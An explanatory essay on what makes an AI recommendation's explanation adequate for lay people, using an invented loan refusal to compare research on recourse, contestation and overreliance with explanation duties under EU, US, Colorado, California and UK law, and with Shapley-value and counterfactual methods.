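# Explaining an AI recommendation to a lay person: what makes an explanation adequate, and whether it helps people challenge the result

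## What an explanation is for and how its effects are measured

An AI recommendation is an output that advises a person or an institution what to decide, such as a credit score, a ranking of job applicants, or an answer to a question about a symptom. Most of the people affected have no training in how the systems work. They get at most a few sentences, in a letter or on a screen, explaining the output. Researchers in a field called explainable AI study these explanations, and their work overlaps with credit and data-protection law, which sometimes requires an institution to give reasons. The researchers ask what an explanation must contain to be adequate, and whether receiving one makes people better at noticing and challenging wrong results.

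In an invented example, a woman applies for a loan of 8,000 euros. The lender's model estimates her risk of default at 0.23, and the lender refuses because its limit is 0.20. The model used a 14-month-old copy of her credit file, which shows two missed payments. She did miss one of them, but the other was her bank's error, which the bank corrected 10 months ago, after the lender's copy was made. She is using 85% of her credit card limit.

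The lender could truthfully tell her any of these things. Which of them she needs depends on what she plans to do next. Without access to the model, she can't tell whether one fewer missed payment would have brought her estimated risk under 0.20, but the lender can find out by running the model again.

### Rejecting a recommendation, contesting a decision

The applicant is a decision subject, a person about whom somebody else decides with the help of an AI system. By contrast, a man thinking of buying a used car who asks an AI system whether the price is fair is a lay user, someone without training in AI or in the field of the decision who receives a recommendation and may act on it. If he doubts the answer, he can ignore it without anyone's agreement, even if his doubt is unfounded.

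So "challenge" means something different for each of them. The car buyer challenges a recommendation by rejecting it. Disbelieving the figure of 0.23 won't get the applicant her loan, so she has to contest the decision by arguing that the lender was wrong to refuse her and should reverse the refusal.

Both positions can occur in one case. A clerk who sees the 0.23 and signs the refusal could have rejected the recommendation, while the applicant can only contest what he did with it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, treat this as the harder situation, because the applicant then has to understand how the clerk used the output as well as how the model produced it. The clerk may use a good prediction badly or use his discretion to make up for a bad one.

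This distinction affects how to read the evidence, because most experiments put participants in the car buyer's position. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people use AI advice. In 20 of them, the participants were novices who worked through tasks with a system's advice. If an explanation helps these participants reject bad advice, that is useful evidence about car buyers but weak evidence about refused applicants, whose success also depends on documents, an open route for complaints and a reviewer with the power to change the result.

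### Recourse and contestation

The applicant can seek approval in two ways. She can accept the refusal as correct, pay down her card and apply again. This is recourse, which means changing her own circumstances to obtain a different decision. Or she can contest the refusal by pointing out that she never missed the payment counted against her and asking the lender to reverse its decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the person believes the decision was correct. A person who seeks recourse accepts that she was a bad risk and tries to change both the risk and the decision, while a person who contests believes she was a good risk all along and that only the decision needs to change.

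Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contestation, which challenges a past one. They also say that recourse presumes the lender and applicant cooperate, while contestation is adversarial, and a lender may have reasons to prefer that nobody finds the error.

A refusal can be "wrong" in two senses. If 0.23 is accurate, about 77 of every 100 applicants like her would repay. "I would have paid you back" is therefore probably true, but without further evidence it gives the lender no reason to change its decision, because the lender accepted errors of this kind when it set its limit at 0.20. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it matches what the person would in fact have done, and epistemically correct if it follows from the true probability given her true data and the lender's chosen limit. The applicant's complaint about the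 missed payment is of the second kind, because she is asking the lender to apply its own rule to accurate data.

Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision. They define contestability by the lower standard, which is information that shows a serious possibility of error. The bank's correction easily meets that standard. Whether it is also enough to overturn the decision depends on what the model returns for a file with one missed payment.

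Recourse may still be the more practical choice for her. She could lower her card use and reapply, and the lender could pull a new credit file that no longer contains the error. But she might spend months paying down debt to make up for an entry that should not have been there, without ever knowing that she was doing so.

### One text, several purposes

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that an explanation should help the person affected understand why an institution reached its decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result in future. They argued that a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, could serve all three aims. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000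 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can understand this without knowing how the model works.

Later writers are less hopeful that a single text can serve every purpose. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) distinguishes two things a refused applicant needs: an explanation of why the lender said no and a recommendation for what she can do to obtain the loan. Huang and Grote go further and argue that the facts useful for recourse hardly overlap with those useful for contesting discrimination. Recourse depends on features that a person can change, such as savings, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns features that she can't easily change, such as race or age.

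A counterfactual may also fail to reveal errors in the data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show too high a ratio of debt to income. The records may be out of date. A counterfactual about that ratio would expose the error, since she could check the figure against her own accounts, but one about something else could be true and still tell her nothing about the error. Their simple remedy is to show people the record and ask them whether it is right.

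The same is true of the 8,000 euro loan. If the lender writes to the applicant that its model estimated her risk of default at 0.23 and that its limit is 0.20, she understands the rule behind the refusal but can do nothing with it. If the letter instead gives high card use as the reason, and lower card use would have changed the result, it serves recourse quite well but directs her attention away from the faulty entry. A third letter might state only that the lender used a copy of her file from 14 months ago with two missed payments on it. This letter explains poorly how the model arrived at 0.23, because it leaves out her card use and doesn't state how much any factor counted, but it is the only one of the three that could lead her to discover the mistake.

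The car buyer has to decide whether to follow this particular answer, rather than undo a past decision or correct a record. He therefore needs information that differs between cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong. A statement that the system is usually accurate isn't enough, because it is the same for every car. Huang and Grote classify these statements as justification. Such assurances bear on whether an institution should use the model at all, for the whole population, and experts have to check them.

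### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

Objective understanding is what a person can correctly say or predict about the system when tested. Felt understanding is how well she thinks she understands it. In the loan case, a researcher could measure objective understanding by asking the applicant how many missed payments the model counted, or whether her estimated risk would rise or fall if her file showed one fewer. To measure felt understanding, the researcher could ask her to rate how clear the reasons were, say from 1 to 7.

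*Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a study that measured tested and self-reported understanding separately. The participants, who were not AI experts, saw explanations of how image classifiers reached their outputs, then picked the most accurate of three classifiers for images they had not seen. The researchers chose images for which only people who understood the explanations could pick correctly. They also asked participants how well they understood, as a supplement to the test.

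The two measures can give different results because people easily mistake a short, clear explanation of one case for knowledge of the whole system. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) links this to what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism better than they do. It also notes that people turn explanations of single cases into general beliefs. The applicant might read "two missed payments" and conclude that this lender refuses everybody with two missed payments, though nothing in the letter supports that. Objective tests can also mislead, since a person can predict a model's behaviour correctly despite misreading the explanation. Testing people's predictions therefore does not necessarily test whether they understood the explanation.

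### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a person's belief that she can depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) define in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* as following or overriding recommendations. They stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since someone short of time may follow a system she distrusts, and someone sure of her own judgement may override one she trusts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) accordingly reports a study that recorded how often participants chose to use a system's predictions and separately asked them how much they felt they relied on it.

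Whether trust in a system is good or bad depends on how reliable the system is. A trust questionnaire doesn't measure reliability, so a rise in trust doesn't by itself show that an explanation works. Ratings of the explanation itself have the same weakness. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which people's ratings of how explainable a system is correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy at the task.

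For challenging a result, it matters which recommendations people follow. Overreliance means following wrong recommendations, while appropriate reliance means following the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Accuracy alone doesn't measure either, as a small calculation shows.

In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 100 recommendations on yes-or-no questions, and 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Because there are only two answers to each question, a person who rejects a wrong recommendation ends up with the correct answer.

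| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 72 | 78 |
| Overreliance | 40% | 70% |

Correct final answers are the right recommendations that people accepted plus the wrong ones that they rejected. Out of 100 cases, there were 60 + 12 = 72 without explanations and 72 + 6 = 78 with them. Reporting only this total would show a six-point improvement but hide the rise in overreliance, from 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations accepted to 14. The total rose because people accepted more recommendations, 86 instead of 68, and most recommendations were right.

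They also got worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, they accepted 75% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 35 points. With explanations, they accepted 90% and 70%, a gap of 20 points. If they had accepted every recommendation without reading it, they would have scored 80, higher than either group in the table, with overreliance at 100%.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The explanations led people to reject 12 fewer correct recommendations and accept 6 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one, people were better off without the explanations, even though their accuracy rose.

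Real experiments show much the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested 240 people on used-car prices. The group with the fullest explanations made more correct decisions than the group with none, but was no better at telling right advice from wrong. However, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies measure reliance on right and wrong outputs separately, while others report only whether the person and system together outperform the person alone.

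Researchers also disagree about what to count as overreliance. The table includes every accepted wrong recommendation, but some of those 14 people might have given the same wrong answer without the system. To find out, a researcher has to ask for an answer both before and after showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this and counts overreliance only when a person starts out correct, sees wrong advice and switches. It does not count cases where the person and the system agree from the start. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the broad count and ten that used the narrow one, while the remaining two examined whether the system's influence on people did good or harm. Two experiments can therefore report different rates of overreliance from similar behaviour.

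*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a different measure, which compares how much people rely on the system with how much a rational decision-maker would in their place. If nothing in the 100 cases helps anyone tell the right recommendations from the wrong ones, the rational policy is to accept all 100, and the people who accepted 86 relied too little. Their overreliance rate is still 70%, because that rate is the share of wrong recommendations they accepted, whether or not they could have recognized them as wrong. An explanation meant to help people reject wrong advice has to help them recognize it.

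## What the law requires an explanation to say

The explanation a lender must write to a refused loan applicant depends on where she lives. An American lender must send her its reasons, or an offer to provide them, without being asked. In the European Union, she generally has to ask for an explanation of her own case. The laws also differ on what counts as a reason and on whether she may see the data behind it, which is important if she disputes an entry in her credit file.

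### The 10-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the person's data) must supply. The article doesn't specify how much information is enough, but the Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

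The dispute began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and said that the calculation gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her.

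In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK, because she couldn't tell from this statement how the company had arrived at her score. After the ruling became final, she asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to enforce it. The city refused because it thought the company had said enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK then sued the city, and the Vienna court that heard the case had to work out exactly what the company should hand over.

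That court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data behind each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that the information was true, so the company would have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. There was reason for suspicion, because the information the company gave CK showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her a bad risk for payments of 10 euros a month.

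The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the GDPR requires all this. Article 22(3) gives a person subject to an automated decision the right to express her point of view, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Court of Justice reasoned that she can't make full use of those rights without understanding the reasons for the decision, so she has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must concisely and intelligibly describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

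A bare formula, such as the one on the expert's list, fails this test, and so does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible to the person who receives it. Under the judgment, the complexity of a system doesn't relieve the controller of the duty to explain it.

The statement about equal weighting, by contrast, was short and readable, but it didn't let CK see how her score was reached, and it may not have described the assessment that led to her being refused the contract. The Court held that if the two assessments differed, the company must explain the one that produced the actual result. The word "actually" in the holding makes this a right to a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what the output in fact depended on.

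The judgment suggests that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that states how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. In the loan example, the lender might write that lower card use would have brought the applicant under its limit. That sentence would probably not be enough on its own, because the judgment also says that she must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the system used them. So the letter should mention her payment history too.

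The explanation need not mention that the model counted two missed payments. Under the judgment, checking the accuracy of the data is a separate matter, covered by the general right in Article 15 to see one's personal data and obtain a copy. That copy includes the wrong entry, so she would do well to request the copy along with the explanation. The controller normally has a month to answer.

A controller also can't withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. It must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow a country to settle that balance in advance. The ruling limits secrecy, but it helps only applicants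 who reach an authority or a court. CK won her Austrian ruling in 2019. More than five years later, the Court answered the questions of interpretation and left the Vienna court to decide her case.

The company that calculated CK's score owed her the explanation, although a different company refused her the contract. This follows from an earlier ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a credit score counts as an automated decision in its own right if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with someone. In the loan example, the lender runs its own model, so it owes the explanation. Having a clerk sign whatever result the limit produces probably doesn't change this, but if the clerk really weighs the application, the decision might fall outside Article 22.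 The applicant would then have much weaker grounds for demanding an explanation.

### Does the AI Act's right to an explanation apply yet?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, even if a human is involved. The organisation (the "deployer") owes the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and so includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The article sets no deadline and doesn't mention confidence, the age of the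 data or a way to contest the decision.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right in October 2026. Under Article 113 of the *EU AI Act*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties. For systems on the Annex III list, Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus neither amends it nor gives it a new date, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026.

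However, the Omnibus also rewrote Article 111(2), which deals with systems already in use. If a high-risk system entered the market or service before the Chapter III date, the Regulation now applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date on. "Operators" includes deployers, and the wording covers the whole Regulation except its outright prohibitions. A credit model that a lender runs today entered service before December 2027, so on the literal wording, the lender doesn't owe anybody an Article 86 explanation of the model's output until it significantly changes the design after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a deadline of 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

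Article 6, which classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk, is a further obstacle. It is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that its model isn't legally a high-risk system yet. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that the legislators could easily have postponed the right to an explanation if they had wanted to. That is a fair answer, but Article 111(2) remains an obstacle.

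The better reading is that Article 86 is in force but probably gives a refused borrower nothing to enforce against a private lender before December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists a grace period for deployers' duty under Article 26(11) to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, so she may not even learn that one was used. For now, an EU applicant has to rely on the GDPR.

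### Specific reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before anyone applied the rule to machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the principal reasons, meaning the few factors that contributed most to the refusal, or tells the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the creditor must supply the reasons within 30 days of her request.

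US Regulation B requires creditors to give specific reasons for denying credit. It expressly rules out telling applicants only that they failed to meet the creditor's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. A letter stating only that the applicant's estimated risk was 0.23 and the limit was 0.20 would therefore be unlawful, even if the figures were accurate.

The official commentary to the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored. It gives creditors some freedom in how they choose the principal reasons, and advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. It also lets a creditor name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

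So the lender could comply by giving two reasons, the applicant's high use of her card limit and her past missed payments. She did miss a payment, so the second reason would look correct to her. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to say that it counted two missed payments.

The regulation also doesn't give the applicant a way to contest the refusal with the lender. The notice must tell her that credit discrimination is illegal and which federal agency supervises the lender. A companion statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is more useful because it requires a lender that relied on a credit bureau's report to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The lender must also give the date of any bureau credit score it used.

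These rights would help many people, but they would mislead the woman in the loan example. A new copy from the bureau would already include the bank's correction, so she would find nothing to dispute. The mistake is still in the lender's older copy, which she would not see.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, has issued guidance on how these requirements apply to AI. In Circular 2022-03, it told creditors that they can't use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing someone credit. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them not to pick the nearest reason from the list of common reasons on its sample form when the real one isn't there. For example, "purchasing history" is too general if a lender cuts someone's credit because of particular spending behaviour.

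The Bureau withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Anyone citing the 2023 circular should check that it is still in effect. Both circulars only explained how the Bureau read existing law, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B bind creditors even without them, and applicants can sue under the Act. The amendments to Regulation B that the Bureau proposed in November 2025 dealt mainly with discrimination claims and special lending programmes, and would not change the notice requirement.

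A lender that can't tell what drove its model's output therefore still can't comply, even though the circular has been withdrawn. The withdrawal removed a public statement of how the federal regulator would apply the rule to AI, which may affect how often anyone enforces the rule.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new act drops the old one's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules*. It focuses instead on telling people about decisions that went against them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Polk says this depends on the state's Attorney General finishing the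 accompanying rules by then.

Those rules are still a draft, which the Attorney General filed on 11 August 2026. On its page on the *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office promised a revised version by 23 September. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets the public hearing for 26 October, and the office will consider comments until at least that day. The details below come from the August draft, the department's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, and may differ from the final text.

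Colorado's duty to explain applies when an organisation uses an automated system to "materially influence" an important decision about someone, in areas such as lending, housing, employment, insurance and education. The system doesn't have to decide alone, so the law covers many decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Within 30 days of a decision against the person, the organisation must send them a written disclosure in plain language. It must use two channels, such as email and post, if it has them, and the draft requires printed letters to use at least 12-point type.

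The disclosure must describe the decision and the roles of the system and any human reviewers in making it. For example, an employer might have to tell a rejected candidate that an automated score and her interviewers' scores counted equally. The disclosure must also give the principal reasons for the decision. Under the draft, as under Regulation B, a reference to internal standards or policies is not enough. The draft does accept "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough.

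In some respects, the Colorado Department of Law's draft rules go further than federal credit law. If a principal reason for a decision is based on a score, the organisation must disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one example, a tenant has to pay a double security deposit. The landlord must tell her that she scored 82 out of 100 for the likelihood of damaging the property, and that the score came from her rental history and credit score. If the reason was an inference, such as a guess about someone's social position based on where they live, the organisation must say so and identify the data it used. It must also disclose any single fact that led to automatic refusal.

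The draft also says that an organisation breaks the law if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons why its system influenced the decision. The federal circular that the Bureau withdrew took much the same position, but Colorado's rule would be binding. Organisations may still withhold trade secrets, as long as they tell the person they are doing so. The draft has nothing like the European procedure, in which an authority or court looks at the secret and decides.

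Much of this doesn't apply to lenders. A creditor that already sends a notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act needn't send a separate Colorado disclosure. It only has to add instructions for getting more information about the system and explain the applicant's rights to access her data, correct it and have a human review the decision. Her first letter might therefore give the same two generic reasons as before, followed by this added information.

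She would have to follow the links. One leads to the system's name, version and developer, and the sources of the data. The draft requires the organisation to name each source, including the original source if the data passed through a broker. She can also request all the personal data used in the decision and the resulting score. This would show her the 0.23 and, more importantly, the second missed payment.

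### Correction and human review in Colorado

Once the applicant has found the error, she can ask the lender to correct it. The lender may ask for documents, and the obvious one to send is the bank's letter admitting its mistake. Under the draft, the person's own word is enough if an organisation got the data from somebody else and has nothing to support the data's accuracy. The lender would probably argue that this provision doesn't apply because it has the old credit file.

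Once her data is corrected, the loan applicant also has a right to reconsideration, which the Colorado Department of Law defines as repeating the decision process with the correct data and sending her the result. The lender might still refuse her, but it would base that decision on her actual record.

Human review is a separate right that applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The organisation must prove, with specific evidence, that a review would be unreasonable. Relevant factors include the harm to the person, whether the decision is reversible, the organisation's size and the cost of the review. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable where the person suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. An applicant for an 8,000 euro loan would probably not qualify for this presumption.

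To count as meaningful, a review must be able to change the outcome. Whenever feasible, the reviewer must be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. The reviewer must know enough about the subject, be trained in what the system considers, and be free from pressure or retaliation by management. The draft also forbids the reviewer to use an automated decision system to help with the review. These conditions address a common worry that a junior employee will look at the same score and confirm it.

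The reviewer has to decide what kind of review could change the result, and in the draft's examples that decision depends heavily on what the person writes in her request. In one, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its system predicts that she won't pay. She sends evidence that an investigation cleared her of some of the rental violations on her record. Running the system again would be pointless because it cannot take the investigation into account, so the reviewer must consider the evidence himself.

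In another example, a shop refuses someone a store credit card and she asks for a human review. The reviewer need only confirm that the system worked as intended and that her credit score was below the threshold. The draft says he doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence. If the loan applicant only asked for a human review, she could get the same kind of answer, because the lender's model also worked as intended. She does much better if she names the wrong entry and asks for correction and reconsideration.

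The organisation must answer within 45 days, saying what kind of review took place, which factors the reviewer considered and why he confirmed or reversed the decision. Those reasons must address the evidence in the person's case, not just restate the system's general logic. Where possible, the organisation must also suspend the original decision in the meantime. Suspension protects a tenant or someone losing a benefit, but it does little for someone who was refused a loan.

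### California

Section 7222 of the regulations under California's consumer privacy act gives a consumer the right to ask how a business used an automated system in a decision about her. The business must tell her the specific purpose for which it used the system, enough about the system's logic for her to understand how it processed her information to produce an output, and the outcome of the decision, including how the business used that output. It normally has 45 days to answer. Businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the state's rules on automated decisions.

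This is closer to the European approach than to Regulation B, because the consumer has to ask for an explanation and receives an account of the logic instead of a short list of principal reasons. The rules cover fewer decisions than Colorado's because they apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover a decision if a person with the knowledge and authority to change it actually considers the output and other relevant information.

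Section 7222 doesn't create a right to appeal. A neighbouring section lets consumers opt out of automated decisions, but in many cases a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

The loan applicant might get nothing from these requirements, because California's privacy act exempts much of the personal information that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already regulate, and a loan file contains that kind of information. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's act applies to various data sets that California's rules exempt, and predicts that the Colorado rules will therefore influence AI policy more widely.

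### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These allow solely automated decisions in more circumstances, though they keep tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. As safeguards, the controller must give a person information about significant decisions it has made about them in this way, and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

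The Act doesn't spell out what that information must contain. The most detailed official answer is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2020. It distinguishes six kinds of explanation:

- rationale: the reasons for the decision, in non-technical language
- responsibility: who was involved, and whom to contact for a human review
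- data: what data went into the decision and how
- fairness: what the organisation did to avoid biased results
- safety and performance: how accurate and reliable the system is
- impact: what effects the system and its decisions may have

An organisation that followed all of this guidance would tell the loan applicant more than any statute described here requires. The guidance is unusual in treating the system's accuracy as something the person affected might want to know. However, it concerns accuracy in general and doesn't require the organisation to say how likely the system is to be right about the applicant.

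The guidance itself was never binding, and the Information Commissioner's Office has marked it as under review because the 2025 Act changed the law it was based on. It remains a good checklist for somebody writing an explanation, but a complaint should be based on the legislation. UK courts may take account of the Court of Justice's ruling that CK had a right to an explanation, but they don't have to follow it because it came after Brexit.

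### The requirements compared

None of these laws requires an organisation to state how confident its system is in an individual case. Nor do they require the explanation to include the age of the data, except that American law requires the date of a credit score. In the table, "no" means that the law doesn't require the item, though an organisation may still include it.

| Law | Who owes it to whom, when and in what form | Reasons | Confidence | Data dates | Route to contest |
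|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person affected; on request, normally within a month; concise and in plain language | Yes, the procedure and principles actually applied | No | No, though a copy of the data may reveal them | Yes, under Article 22(3) |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected; no deadline; "clear and meaningful"; probably little practical effect on private lenders before December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | No | No |
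| US: Regulation B | Creditor to the applicant; within 30 days of a completed application; written notice | Yes, specific principal reasons, or an offer to supply them | No | No, but a separate statute requires a date for credit scores | Not with the lender; a separate statute allows disputes with the credit bureau |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 and the August 2026 draft rules | Deployer to the consumer; within 30 days of the decision; written, in plain language | Yes, specific principal reasons; lenders may use their federal notice | No, though some disclosures must include the score | No, only the date on which the decision takes effect | Yes: correction, reconsideration and, where commercially reasonable, human review |
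| California: section 7222 | Business to the consumer; on request, normally within 45 days | The system's logic, the outcome and how the business used the output | No | No | Not in this section; some businesses offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out |
| UK: 2025 Act and the 2020 guidance | Controller to the person affected; the Act prescribes no detailed form | The Act requires information about the decision; the guidance recommends reasons | No, though the guidance recommends describing the system's accuracy | No | Yes: representations, human intervention and contestation |

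## Choosing and writing the reasons

The laws require reasons but leave the lender to work out what they are. In the loan example, the lender has to find out what the model's 0.23 depended on, then decide how much of that to tell the applicant and how to word it so she can understand it.

### Dividing up the score

Feature attribution is a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, which the field calls features, and gives each a share. It needs a starting point, here an applicant with average values on everything, whose estimated risk is 0.10. For the woman in the example, the lender's software returns these shares:

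| | Share of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0.10 |
| Missed payments | +0.07 |
| Card use | +0.05 |
| Short time at address | +0.03 |
| Income | −0.02 |
| Her estimated risk | 0.23 |

Her income is slightly better than average, so its share is negative.

To calculate the shares, the software starts with the average applicant and swaps in the woman's values one factor at a time, recording how far the estimate moves each time. The order affects the shares. Suppose her payment record alone raises the estimate by 0.05 and her card use alone raises it by 0.03, but together they raise it by 0.12, because missed payments count for more in this model when someone is close to her card limit. The software adds the extra 0.04 to the share of whichever factor it swaps in second.

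The usual solution, from game theory, is to go through every possible order (24 for four factors) and average the results. These averages are called Shapley values. Missed payments get 0.05 in half the orders and 0.09 in the other half, so their share is 0.07. Card use gets 0.03 or 0.07, so its share is 0.05. The method is very popular. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP, a software package that calculates such shares, had 193 million downloads by February 2024, compared with 1.5 million for a package that generates counterfactuals.

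Because the shares add up to exactly 0.23, an applicant might think she can subtract them separately. She might take off the 0.05 for card use and conclude that with average card use her result would have been 0.18. The model would actually return 0.16, because the extra 0.04 would disappear as well. She also can't halve the 0.07 to find out how much the bank's mistaken entry added. That would put her at 0.195, just under the limit, but two missed payments may not add exactly twice as much as one.

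The shares also depend on the starting point. If they are measured from an average applicant, they explain why her risk is higher than average, which is slightly different from why the lender refused her. Suppose that people who only just get a loan have usually moved house recently too. If the shares were measured from one of them, her short time at her address would contribute almost nothing and would drop off the list of reasons.

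### From shares to principal reasons

To get the principal reasons from the table, the lender ranks the shares that raised her risk and names the largest, which are missed payments, card use and a short time at her address. It leaves out income, which lowered her risk.

The official commentary to Regulation B describes two other ways to choose the reasons. The creditor can compare the applicant on each factor with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants, and name the factors on which she falls furthest short. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that both methods select the factors on which she did worst, which may not be the ones she could most easily improve. They also say it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

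A list of principal reasons gives the applicant the factors that counted most against her. It usually leaves out how much each factor counted and what would have been enough for approval. Sometimes it also leaves out the direction, since a creditor may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. If the model's risk estimate rises over part of a factor's range and falls over another, she can't guess the direction herself.

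Some of the benefit may come before anyone reads the notice. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) cites an officer of one creditor who said the duty makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world that they rely on a given variable. The paper also cites analysts who find the notices rarely actionable or consumer-friendly, so the effect on developers may be the better argument for them.

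### Finding a counterfactual

To find a counterfactual, the lender lowers the card use in steps from 85%, keeps everything else in the file the same, and reruns the model at each step until the estimate falls below 0.20. At 60%, the estimate is 0.19. The lender can then write, "Had your card use been 60%, the estimate would have been 0.19, and we would have approved the loan."

Software searches across all the factors for the smallest change that reverses the decision, so it needs a rule for comparing changes in different factors, such as a drop of 25 percentage points in card use and an extra year at the same address. Most methods scale each factor by how widely it varies in the lender's data. Barocas and colleagues object that this makes the answer rather arbitrary. A year in a job might count as much as 5,000 dollars of income with one lender's data and 10,000 with a competitor's, so the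 two lenders could give the same person different explanations.

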